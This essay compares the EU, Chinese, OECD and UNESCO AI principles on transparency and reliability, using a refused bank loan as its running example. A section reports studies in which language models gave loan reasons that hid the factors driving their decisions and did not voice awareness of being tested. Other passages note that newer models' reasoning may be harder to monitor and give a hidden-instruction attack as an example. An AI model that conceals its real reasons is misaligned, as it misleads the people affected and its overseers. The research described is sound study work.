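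Negotiators of the UNESCO Recommendation reached agreement partly by replacing contested terms. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, reports that Yi Zeng, a Chinese member of the drafting group, proposed "harmonious symbiosis" between humans and AI as a core value. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved. Others could not accept "harmony" or the Chinese diplomatic phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind", so the final version instead refers to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Experts from various countries still regarded the result as a real gain for non-Western values, because the Recommendation also protects the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment.

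The leaders of the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies that does not include China, issued the eleven Hiroshima principles on 30 October 2023. The principles, and a code of conduct based on them, are for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. They are more like a list of tasks than the earlier texts are, and the tasks include testing systems before release, reporting publicly on the systems' limits and marking AI-generated content.

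China has other AI principles besides the national ones. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) on 25 May, with Zeng as lead drafter. They encourage research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, whereas the national committee wrote only of "increasingly advanced AI". They also call for "optimizing symbiosis" between humans and machines. In an interview that Zhu quotes, Zeng called human-centred principles somewhat short-sighted, because future AI systems might become conscious or moral agents, and people would then have to change too.

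The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023) is mainly about relations between states. It calls on suppliers of AI products to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which sounds like a complaint about American export controls on chips. It also supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. The EU guidelines contain none of this, because they are meant for people who build and use AI systems.

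In July 2026 China followed the Initiative with an action plan on international AI ethics governance, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai under the joint guidance of its industry ministry. According to *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, the plan calls on countries to address ethics throughout a system's life cycle, sort risks into categories and levels, and develop agile governance, all "in light of their national conditions". The ministry also intends to promote open-source tools for explainability, privacy protection and bias reduction. Xinhua places the plan within a framework the United Nations has already agreed, but names no other government that has endorsed the plan.

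Of all these sets, European governments and China have jointly endorsed only the G20's and UNESCO's.

### Counting the principles

The best-known count of the principles that AI guidelines share is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019). It covers 84 documents, and no principle appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The documents came from four web pages that listed AI guidelines, Google searches on phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and the references in the documents these turned up. The search ended on 23 April 2019. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two then sorted the tags into eleven groups.

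Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), chose a smaller group of 36 prominent documents and sorted 47 separate principles into eight themes. They suggested that the themes might form the "normative core" of an approach to AI based on principles. Their percentages are higher than those of Jobin and colleagues for every topic that the two studies share:

| Topic | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) |
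|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety and security | 71% | 81% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |

Privacy appears in nearly all the documents in one study but in only slightly more than half in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from which documents each study included. Prominent general statements on AI tend to cover the full range of principles, while the larger collection also includes papers on narrower subjects, such as robotics or radiology.

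*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of the three studies. The researchers combined two existing collections, searched the web for more documents, and ended with 200 from 37 countries. One of the collections grew out of *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), a project by Zeng and two co-authors that started with 27 sets of principles. Corrêa and colleagues sorted the contents into 17 groups. The five most common were the same as in the 2019 study, except that a group for reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, present in 78% of the documents, replaced avoiding harm. They classed 98% of the documents as containing non-binding guidance, and found that only 2% offered practical tools for carrying it out.

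They also found that governments mentioned transparency most often (89.5% of their documents), companies reliability (87.5%) and campaign groups fairness (88.2%). Differences between continents were smaller. In the Asian documents, doing good and avoiding harm came fifth, with 74%, just ahead of accountability with 70%. That gap amounts to a single document, because the sample had only about two dozen from Asia.

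### What a count can show

A count of topics is good evidence of which ones the drafters felt they had to mention and which they left out. Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 14 of their 84 documents and solidarity in six. But *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* points out that frequency is a poor guide to importance, since a concern may be rare only because the groups that hold it have not yet entered the debate.

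The most quoted of these studies, by Jobin and colleagues, also does not measure agreement between Europe and China, because it includes no documents from China. They searched in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. The EU guidelines came out two weeks before the search ended and were included, but the Beijing principles and China's national principles came out too late. The "global convergence" they report is among mostly Western documents, 34 of them from the United States and Britain. Corrêa and colleagues had 11 Chinese documents, 5.5% of their sample, and attributed the low number partly to the languages they could read.

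The documents are also not independent of one another. The 2019 list includes three annual reports from the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, and two editions of one text by the engineers' association IEEE. It also includes the EU guidelines and the AI4People framework, from which the European experts had taken their first set of ethical principles. A count includes each of these documents separately, even though some repeat or borrow from others.

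A bigger difficulty is that researchers have to group principles before they can count them, and the broader the groups, the more agreement they find. Corrêa and colleagues put freedom, autonomy, democratic values and "technological sovereignty" in one group, so a campaign group that wants AI kept out of elections and a government that wants to make its own chips would both count as supporting the same principle. Their reliability group also covers safety, security and trustworthiness, so their count cannot show how European and Chinese uses of those terms differ.

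Sets of principles may use the same word to mean different things. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of fairness, which the Internet Society, an international non-profit, used to mean that AI "provides socio-economic opportunities for all", while New Zealand's AI Forum used it to mean that AI systems "do not unjustly harm". A company could satisfy the AI Forum's definition by doing nothing, but not the Internet Society's.

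Jobin and colleagues reported that the documents diverged on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they apply to, and how to put them into practice. Measures that serve one principle can also conflict with another. For instance, developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while privacy requires that people can withhold their data. Ienca and Vayena (2020) surveyed the field again for the Council of Europe and also found apparent agreement that AI should be ethical, but disagreement about what that involves.

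### Limits and directions

Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, question how far the EU guidelines and the Chinese principles agree. They accept that both texts promote fairness, robustness, privacy, safety and transparency. But they argue that people with different moral outlooks often disagree about which questions to ask, so they can adopt the same list of principles without sharing an ethics.

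Fung and Etienne argue that the European experts set limits to protect individuals from known harms, written as conditions that a system has to meet, in the manner of Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty. In their view, the Chinese committee instead described an ideal that developers can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They support this with two pairs of quotations. In Europe the development of AI "must be fair", while in China it should eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". The EU "requires processes to be transparent", while China wants developers to "continuously improve" transparency.

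Fung and Etienne find a similar contrast in whom the principles protect. The European experts wrote about fairness to people of a particular gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese committee wrote about industries, regions and data monopolies. On privacy, they say Europeans want protection from both companies and the state, whereas the Chinese principles are aimed at companies and criminals and leave the state with full access.

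Fung and Etienne explain the difference largely by culture. They argue that Chinese government has a Confucian tradition of rule for the people by a capable and virtuous elite, which values harmony and expects self-discipline from everyone. They trace European attitudes to the Enlightenment's defence of individual freedom and to the experience of totalitarianism. Public opinion and popular culture add to the difference. Around 70% of Chinese respondents in a 2018 survey said they trusted AI, while in France 37% of people thought AI had been good for society and 47% thought it had been bad. Murderous machines are also much more common in Western films than in Chinese science fiction. Fung and Etienne conclude that the Chinese committee could assume public trust, while the European experts had to find conditions under which people might grant it.

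### Testing the wording

The European sentence on fairness does use "must", but the whole document is voluntary. The experts asked practitioners only to always strive to follow their four ethical principles, and they wrote most of the seven requirements with "should". They used "should" even in the section on trade-offs, where they came closest to a prohibition.

They also qualified some of their demands. Developers should remove discriminatory bias when they collect data "where possible", and decisions should be explainable "to the extent possible". These phrases seem to mean much the same as "as much as possible".

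The Chinese half of that comparison is doubtful as well. Fung and Etienne took their quotation from the China Daily version. DigiChina's translation has no equivalent phrase, so it probably came from China Daily's translators, not the committee. The word "gradually", which China Daily leaves out of the fifth principle, would have been a better example.

Their quotation about transparency is accurate. The committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019) asked for continuous improvement in transparency, and for auditability only "gradually". The European experts wrote nothing quite like either phrase. But a requirement for auditability is also a limit, even without a deadline.

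Counting "must" and "should" is of limited use for comparing principles across languages. In DigiChina's translation of the Chinese principles, "should" appears twelve times and "must" never. But "should" there usually stands for *ying*, and Chinese statutes impose legal duties with the closely related *yingdang*, which translators often render as "shall" or "must". A translator could have used "must" in the principles without changing their meaning much. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text of the Initiative, "must" appears once, in a sentence about "developing AI for good", which is one of the vaguest in the document.

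Fung and Etienne also observe that the Chinese principles use the word "promote" very often. In DigiChina's translation it occurs a dozen times. It is common in the passages on economic development and international cooperation but absent from the principles on privacy, safety and control, and responsibility. There the committee used firmer language, for instance that developers and users should "strictly abide" by the law. The Chinese text sets general aims rather than limits mostly where it deals with industrial policy, a subject on which the European experts also set few limits.

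The texts fit badly with two of their broader claims, that China's approach to AI ethics is not speculative and that it deals with what AI is doing rather than what it might become. The eighth Chinese principle calls for continuing research into the risks of more advanced AI, and the Beijing principles mention superintelligence by name. The European experts, by contrast, put their examples of such risks in a footnote.

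Fung and Etienne also say that the Chinese principles "are not paths to regulation". The day after the committee published them, Zhang (2019) reported in China Daily, in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, that experts expected them to guide both scientists and lawmakers. Du (2025), in the doctoral dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, compared policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that China heavily emphasized binding legislation, which made up 37.9% of the Chinese references to ways of regulating AI. That figure is another count of mentions, with the usual weaknesses, and it covers far more than the 2019 principles. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese officials prefer to guide developers by moral example. Fung and Etienne themselves note that China already had strict rules on personal data.

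The contrast over fairness holds for 2019, although the second Chinese principle does cover bias in data and algorithms. The contrast had weakened by 2023, when the Global AI Governance Initiative opposed discrimination based on "ethnicities, beliefs, nationalities, genders", a list that would fit in a European document.

The argument about privacy depends more on Chinese practice than on the text. The fourth principle opposes any illegal collection of personal information and makes no exception for the state. Fung and Etienne are probably right that it does not restrain the state in practice. They describe a nationwide facial recognition system that catches criminals and people guilty of petty misbehaviour. China later approved UNESCO's sentence against mass surveillance, which suggests that a government's signature is an even weaker guide to its conduct than the wording is.

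### Culture or administration

Confucian tradition is difficult to test as an explanation with only two documents, because China and the EU also differ in language, political system, wealth, legal history and much else, any of which could have affected the drafting. A better test would compare China with other countries that share the tradition. Fung and Etienne mention one, Japan, where people have little trust in their government but are fairly optimistic about AI. The survey they cite found that 65% of respondents in Japan thought AI was good for society, as did 67% in India, which has no significant Confucian tradition. Optimism about AI therefore doesn't seem to require either a Confucian tradition or trust in government.

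This explanation also has trouble accounting for the change in the Chinese wording on discrimination, since a tradition more than two thousand years old should not produce different wording in 2019 and 2023. The different purposes of the two texts explain the change more easily. The 2019 committee was writing for Chinese developers and officials under a national plan for the industry, while in 2023 the foreign ministry wanted support from other governments.

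Administrative habit could explain much of the remaining difference. A Chinese committee under a ministry typically states a general direction and leaves the details to regulators, local governments and standards bodies. Words like "gradually" are part of this official style. The foreign ministry's Initiative uses the word about binding law, not moral ideals: "We should gradually establish and improve relevant laws, regulations and rules". The European experts, by contrast, had to give developers something they could apply, down to a list of questions.

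The two groups also started from different laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since May 2018, so the European experts could demand privacy in firm language without adding costs for companies that already obeyed it. China had no comprehensive law on personal data until 2021. Zhu notes that the Chinese law resembles the European one, which suggests that the two sides don't mean entirely different things by privacy.

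Politics also affects the discussion, most obviously through what people leave out. Zhu reviewed 262 articles on AI ethics published in leading Chinese social science journals between 2011 and 2020. Privacy was the most common concern, with 99 articles, but the articles rarely discussed the government's own uses of AI, such as facial recognition surveillance and social credit systems. Most of the scandals they cited were foreign, and Google and Facebook came up most often. Zhu suggests that the scholars may have been avoiding controversy or that the journals may have filtered out criticism, but leaves the question open. Fung and Etienne see citizens as readily accepting the state's access to their data, but some people may stay silent because they think it unwise to object.

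Culture may still have influenced the principles. Zeng's idea of symbiosis draws on the Chinese philosophy of harmony, and some of the scholars in Zhu's sample argued that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism all place less weight on human superiority than Western thought does, though others defended putting humans first. But almost any Chinese document would confirm the Confucian account if its defenders also treated China's administrative style as a product of Confucian government.

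The same articles give a rough idea of how Chinese scholars saw the choice between limits and directions. New legislation was among their most popular proposals, with support in 69 articles, while 52 supported issuing ethical principles. The scholars cited the EU guidelines in 40 articles and the Chinese principles in 21. A few analysed the European text as a bid for influence over international standards, but they mostly treated the guidelines they cited, foreign or domestic, as standards to follow or good examples of how to govern AI.

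## What the texts ask for under transparency

Transparency was the most common principle in the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, but people who call for it can mean at least four things. Suppose a bank buys a model to decide on loans, and the model refuses an applicant whose credit file still lists a debt she repaid last year. The bank could give her notice by telling her that software made the decision. It could provide disclosure by publishing a description of the model, including its training data and error rate. It could provide traceability by storing her file, the model version and the output so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. Explainability would let the bank tell her that the repaid debt led to the refusal.

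A bank can give notice, keep records or give reasons without doing the other two. If it only gave notice, the applicant would know that a machine had refused her but not why. It could keep complete records without her ever knowing they existed. Only the real reasons for the refusal would lead her straight to the false entry.

### Who can expect what, and when

Long and colleagues follow the European experts in dividing transparency into traceability, explainability and communication, which covers notice and part of disclosure. The Chinese committee put transparency and explainability in its fifth principle and a "right to know" in its fourth and sixth. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), cited here in its 2024 revision, and the UNESCO Recommendation of 2021 address the same topics.

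| | EU guidelines | Chinese principles | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Anyone dealing with an AI system, who can switch to a human where necessary | No explicit duty, though the "right to know" may cover it | Everyone involved or affected, including at work, when they interact with AI | Users of a product or service that relies on AI, and people about whom AI helps to make a decision |
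| **Disclosure** | Practitioners and users learn the system's abilities and limits; the reasons for its design and use are available | Individuals have a right to know about the use of their data (fourth); people receive notice of risks and impacts when AI is in use (sixth) | General information on abilities and limits, with no set time | Information suited to each audience; possibly code or data where there is a serious threat to human rights |
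| **Traceability** | Developers document data, algorithms and decisions as thoroughly as possible; no set recipient | Systems achieve it "gradually"; no recipient or date | Developers and operators keep records throughout the life cycle, to analyse outputs and answer inquiries | Systems and institutions provide for it, especially where human rights are at stake |
| **Reasons** | People whose lives the system significantly affects, on demand and in good time | Explainability improves continuously; nobody in particular can ask for reasons | People affected, "where feasible and useful"; those harmed also get what they need to challenge the output | People whose rights or freedoms a decision affects; with the decision itself if the effects are serious or hard to reverse |

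Of the four texts, the UNESCO Recommendation is the most demanding about giving people reasons for decisions. It also says people should be able to make their case to a designated staff member who can correct the decision. China approved it along with every other UNESCO member, so the Chinese government has endorsed an entitlement to reasons that its own expert committee had left out two years earlier.

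In the OECD text, the limit "where feasible and useful" applies to reasons but not to the information people need to challenge a decision. A bank that could not explain its model would still have to give a refused applicant information she could use to challenge the refusal, such as the credit file it had used. In this case the file would be enough, because the applicant would recognise the debt.

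The documents also differ on which principle covers record-keeping. The European experts put traceability under transparency, and the Chinese committee put it under "safe and controllable". The OECD moved it to accountability in 2024, which makes some sense, since people mostly need records when investigating something that has gone wrong.

### The refused loan under the two main texts

Under the EU guidelines, the applicant could ask whether she had dealt with an AI system and, where necessary, ask for a human instead. A loan refusal surely has a significant impact on her life, so she could also demand an explanation that a layperson would understand, and seek redress if the decision was wrong. But the experts did not define what counts as a suitable explanation. The bank might tell her that it weighs forty factors, that her debts were too high, or that she would have got the loan without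 one particular debt. Only the last would be much use to her, and the guidelines do not specify it. They also do not specify whether she can see the bank's records.

The loan applicant would get less from the Chinese principles. Under the fourth, she could ask what personal data the bank collects and withdraw her consent to its use, though doing so is unlikely to get her the loan. Under the sixth, the bank should have warned her of possible risks and impacts. DigiChina translates this clause as ensuring "the human right to know", which could refer to the applicant, the bank's staff or people in general. Neither principle entitles her to the reasons for the refusal.

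Under the EU guidelines, the bank's engineer has to document the data and the algorithms, and can expect to learn the model's abilities and limits from the company that built it. If the company calls its training data a trade secret, the transparency requirement provides no way to resolve the dispute. The Chinese committee wanted a mechanism that assigns responsibilities to developers, users and beneficiaries. This might make clear who is to blame for a bad decision, but it would not give the engineer access to the company's data.

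A banking regulator could use the EU guidelines to ask for an explanation suited to an expert, the records behind the refusal, and evidence that someone had audited the model. The guidelines set no period for keeping the records, so the bank might already have deleted them. The fifth Chinese principle lists auditability, supervisability and traceability, all more useful to a regulator than to an applicant. But systems have to achieve them only "gradually", so the bank could reply that it was still working on them.

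Neither text gives any of these people a legal claim. As written, though, the European text gives the applicant the strongest position, while the Chinese text is more useful to whoever supervises the bank. Neither text includes a test of whether an explanation is true.

### How to explain a model's decision

Some models are easy to explain. A traditional credit score adds and subtracts points for income, debts and missed payments, so the bank can see the reasons for a score in the calculation. Long and colleagues call such a model interpretable, because its designers made it understandable from the start. They use "explainable AI" for methods that help people understand the results of other models.

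One such method, LIME, explains a single decision. A program makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might show that debts mattered about twice as much as income for applicants similar to this one. It is an approximation and can be wrong for applicants in very different circumstances.

Another method uses Shapley values, from game theory, to divide the result among the factors. Suppose the model gives an average applicant a 50% chance of approval. One applicant's income alone would lower that figure to 40%, her debts alone to 45%, and the two together to 20%. Income therefore lowers her chance by 10 points if the program adds it first, and by 25 points if it adds income after debts. Income's share is the average, 17.5 points. The same calculation for debts gives 5 and 20 points, an average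 of 12.5, and the two shares add up to the full drop of 30 points. Twenty factors can be added in more than two quintillion orders, so programs usually rely on samples or shortcuts. They also have to fill in values for the factors they leave out, often using those of other applicants, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same refusal.

The European guidelines acknowledge that, even with these methods, it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. Traceability, auditability and clear information about the system may then have to replace an explanation. The right to demand reasons is therefore weaker for systems that are harder to understand.

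### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

Language models seem to solve this problem because they can write explanations in ordinary words. Many now produce a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. A bank could forward this passage to the applicant. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

A common way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint in a question, find the cases where it changes the model's answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier experiments of this kind, including one in which models trained specifically for reasoning mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time.

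*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested something much closer to the bank's problem. Seven language models acted as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. An automated program proposed details that might affect the decisions, such as gender or writing style, and produced two versions of each application that differed only in that detail. The researchers then examined the pairs in which the model approved one version and rejected the other. If the detail makes no difference, reversals should be about equally common in both directions, and a statistical test can show whether the imbalance is too large to be chance. They counted a factor as unstated if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

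All seven models had at least one unstated factor in their loan decisions, with effects ranging from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Five models favoured women, by up to 2.8 points. Three favoured applicants with good English, and two favoured applications in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4, from the American company Anthropic, approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, a net difference of about 90 applications in 2,500, although only a single sentence mentioned the applicant's religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it cited the ratio of debt to income when it rejected the first application, then approved the second on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

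An applicant who received either explanation would find nothing wrong with it, since the ratio was accurate and reasonable for a bank to consider. The problem shows up only when someone compares many pairs of applications. The bank or an outside auditor with access to the model can do this, but an individual using the European right to an explanation cannot.

The study used a program to write the altered applications, and some may have differed in more than the intended detail, even though a quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors. An automated judge decided whether the reasoning cited a factor, and it agreed with human readers 84% of the time, but most of its errors made the models look more open than they were. The researchers also counted a factor as stated when a model mentioned it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this, for instance by calling an applicant's background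 "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model could dismiss a factor this way and still let it affect the decision, so the true number of misleading explanations may be higher than the study reported.

In a separate check, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases and either hide or state them. Their method caught 85% of the hidden biases and flagged none of the stated ones. The method therefore works reasonably well, at least for biases someone has thought to look for.

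Other measurements also suggest that reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to detect bias. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested five models for 11 kinds of bias. In most cases, the correlation between bias in the written reasoning and bias in the final answer was below 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between how faithful the reasoning was and whether the answer was right, so a bank that predicts defaults very accurately could still be giving its customers false reasons for its decisions.

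*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work showing that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single figure can describe all the results. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, though far from perfect. But Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unstated biases in loan decisions by one such model as in those by a counterpart without the training.

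All seven of their models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to monitor. Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models' written reasoning may leave out more of what determines their answers, though this does not mean that they give false reasons more often.

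### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find a model's reasons without relying on what it writes. They study its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. For years Anthropic's team hoped to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey, a member of the team, wrote that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The shift came partly from worry that models' written reasoning will reveal less of what they compute, and partly from the need to investigate cases in which AI systems had misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

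Both teams still study what goes on inside models, but with more practical aims. Anthropic has had some success translating activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a model to do this. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original.

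The descriptions revealed personal traits, such as gender or occupation, that a model could infer from a user's messages. They also helped the researchers find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested but had not written this in its output. A bank might use such a tool to discover that its model had inferred an applicant's gender, but the bank would still have to show that gender affected the decision. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers had to check their findings with other methods.

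Some researchers are optimistic about understanding the mechanisms themselves. Many had stopped studying single neurons, the small units that make up a network, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that older designs and weak tools mostly caused this problem, and that people can now understand most neurons even in the largest models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

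If these results hold up, they will make models much easier to study. But a bank would still be far from able to explain a refusal, because Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. A list of several hundred neurons would in a sense be a complete explanation, but a layperson couldn't use it. Someone would have to shorten it, and might leave out something important.

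### Explanation and accuracy

The European experts warned that developers may have to trade a system's accuracy against how easily it can be explained. Long and colleagues quote an older statement of the same view, that "simple interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". For example, a points system for loans might deduct the same amount for a large debt whoever owes it, although the debt is a small risk for a newly qualified surgeon and a serious one for someone with irregular work. A more complex model can learn how debt and job combine to affect risk, but people then find it harder to see how it uses them.

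Others deny that there has to be a trade-off. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data has meaningful categories, such as income, age and payment history. She concluded that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

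The two sides may mostly have different kinds of data in mind. An image consists of millions of pixels that mean little individually, and nobody has found a short formula that recognises faces from them. Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of numbers, which is the form loan applications usually take. A bank can test the argument by training a simple model and a complex one on the same past loans, then comparing their predictions on loans left out of the training data. If the simple model does equally well, the bank loses no accuracy by choosing the model it can explain.

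The first version of the European assessment list included a question about whether developers had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible. If a more complex model is better, the guidelines require the bank to document the trade-off but do not indicate how much accuracy it should give up for explainability. The Chinese committee did not mention a conflict between the two. Under its fifth principle, explainability and reliability should both improve continuously, so a bank that replaced its points system with a more accurate but opaque model would be following only the part about reliability.

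## What the texts ask for under reliability and robustness

A more accurate model can still be less reliable than the one it replaces. The bank's new model might predict defaults well on average but badly for farmers, or give two different answers when a clerk submits the same form twice. Five properties are easy to confuse here, and a simple test can show that a system lacks any one of them:

| Property | Meaning | Test that could show its absence |
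|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The outputs are correct | Run the model on old loans and count its wrong predictions |
| Reliability | The system works as intended, consistently, over the inputs and situations its makers had in mind | Compare the error rates for each branch and type of customer |
| Reproducibility | The same input under the same conditions gives the same output | Submit one application twice |
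| Robustness | The system keeps working acceptably when something goes wrong or changes | Leave a field blank, or write the date in another format |
| Resilience to attack | The system withstands people who try to subvert it | Hide an instruction to approve the loan in an attached letter |

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A model that refuses every applicant is reproducible but useless to the bank. Resilience to attack is the part of robustness that concerns deliberate interference, so a model might handle blank fields well and still follow the hidden instruction. Two identical answers don't guarantee a third, so passing a reproducibility test proves less than failing one.

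### Three clauses without a number

The European experts covered all five properties. They divided "technical robustness and safety" into four parts: resilience to attack, a fallback plan with general safety, accuracy, and reliability together with reproducibility. If a system can't avoid occasional errors, they wanted it to indicate how likely those errors are. As a fallback, the system might switch to simpler rules or ask a person before continuing.

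The Chinese committee named fewer properties. Under its fifth principle, reliability, robustness and *kang ganrao xing* (resistance to interference) should improve continuously, but the principle does not mention accuracy or reproducibility. DigiChina translates *kang ganrao xing* as "tamper-resistance", but later official usage supports the broader translation. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes systems with weak robustness as vulnerable to complex, changing surroundings or to "malicious interference", and "malicious" would be unnecessary if *ganrao* always meant tampering.

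Under the OECD clause, as revised in 2024, AI systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable" risks to safety or security. The clause does not name accuracy or reliability either. The revision also added a call for mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves. The OECD's separate explanation, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, leaves the meaning of "unreasonable" to existing laws, such as consumer protection law, and to governments, which have to decide how far those laws apply to AI.

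None of the three texts sets a numerical threshold for reliability. A single figure for all AI would make little sense, because a film recommender can acceptably be wrong far more often than a heart monitor. But engineers routinely set such figures for specific uses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

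Low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing alone. After n independent test runs without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that a system's true failure rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 flawless runs, and the aviation target would take three billion flawless hours. Aircraft engineers avoid some of this testing by calculating from the known failure rates of components, but a trained model has no such components. The severity of failures also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so two agents with the same failure rate can carry very different risks.

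The drafters of all three texts could still have added a sentence requiring every maker to choose and publish a threshold, without agreeing on any figure themselves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly recommends that banks and other financial firms fix minimum acceptable results, or "floors", before testing begins, so that a firm can't see its results first and put the floor just beneath them. The profile also keeps the measures separate, so that a good score on one can't hide a bad score on another.

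### A classifier meets a different scanner

*Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts from a digital slide how a laboratory preserved a tissue sample. It was right on 89% of the test slides from its home institution, which used a Leica scanner, and on 81% of slides from another Leica model. Accuracy fell to 56% at a hospital in Augsburg with a Philips scanner and to 50% in Regensburg with a 3DHISTECH scanner. The paper attributes the drop to the scanners, although hospitals can also differ in how they prepare their slides.

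A classifier can also fail at a new hospital while keeping most of its ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. It usually gives each image a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a fixed cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and at the first hospital patients with fluid in their lungs score about 0.6 and healthy patients about 0.3. If images from the second hospital all score 0.2 lower, the sick patients still score higher than the healthy ones, but the classifier misses them because their scores are now below the cut-off.

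*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports a similar case. One model, tuned on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, detected 42.4% of the cases of fluid in the lungs there, but only 0.8% on images from another American hospital. Yet it still scored a patient with the condition above one without it more than 82% of the time. Some other conditions became easier to detect at the new hospitals, so the kinds of errors changed as well as their number. Resetting the score cut-off using local images might correct much of the problem, but only if somebody notices it.

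False alarms can rise too. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies, all of which found lower performance on outside data. In one, the system still found about 85% of the patients who had the condition, but the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70% when it was used on older trauma patients. If 100 patients in 1,000 have the condition, that drop raises the number of false alarms from 54 to 270, and about three in four alarms are false. Performance fell much less for other systems. For one trained on varied data from several hospitals, it fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%.

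The failed slide classifier most clearly breaches the European demand for reliability, provided its makers meant other hospitals to use it. It would also breach the demand for accuracy if it didn't indicate that its errors had become more likely. It doesn't breach the demand for reproducibility, because it could give the same slide the same wrong answer every time. Under the OECD clause, use with another common scanner is surely foreseeable, and a classifier that is wrong half the time is not functioning appropriately.

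The makers might reply that their manual allowed only Leica scanners. That would be a fair defence against the charge of unreliability, because reliability depends on what a system is for, but the OECD clause also covers foreseeable misuse. The Chinese clause is harder to breach. A different scanner is a form of interference, so the classifier needs more *kang ganrao xing* (resistance to interference), but a company that improves it in the next version has done what the committee asked. Someone who read only DigiChina's translation, "tamper-resistance", might conclude that this part of the clause didn't apply, since nobody had tampered with anything.

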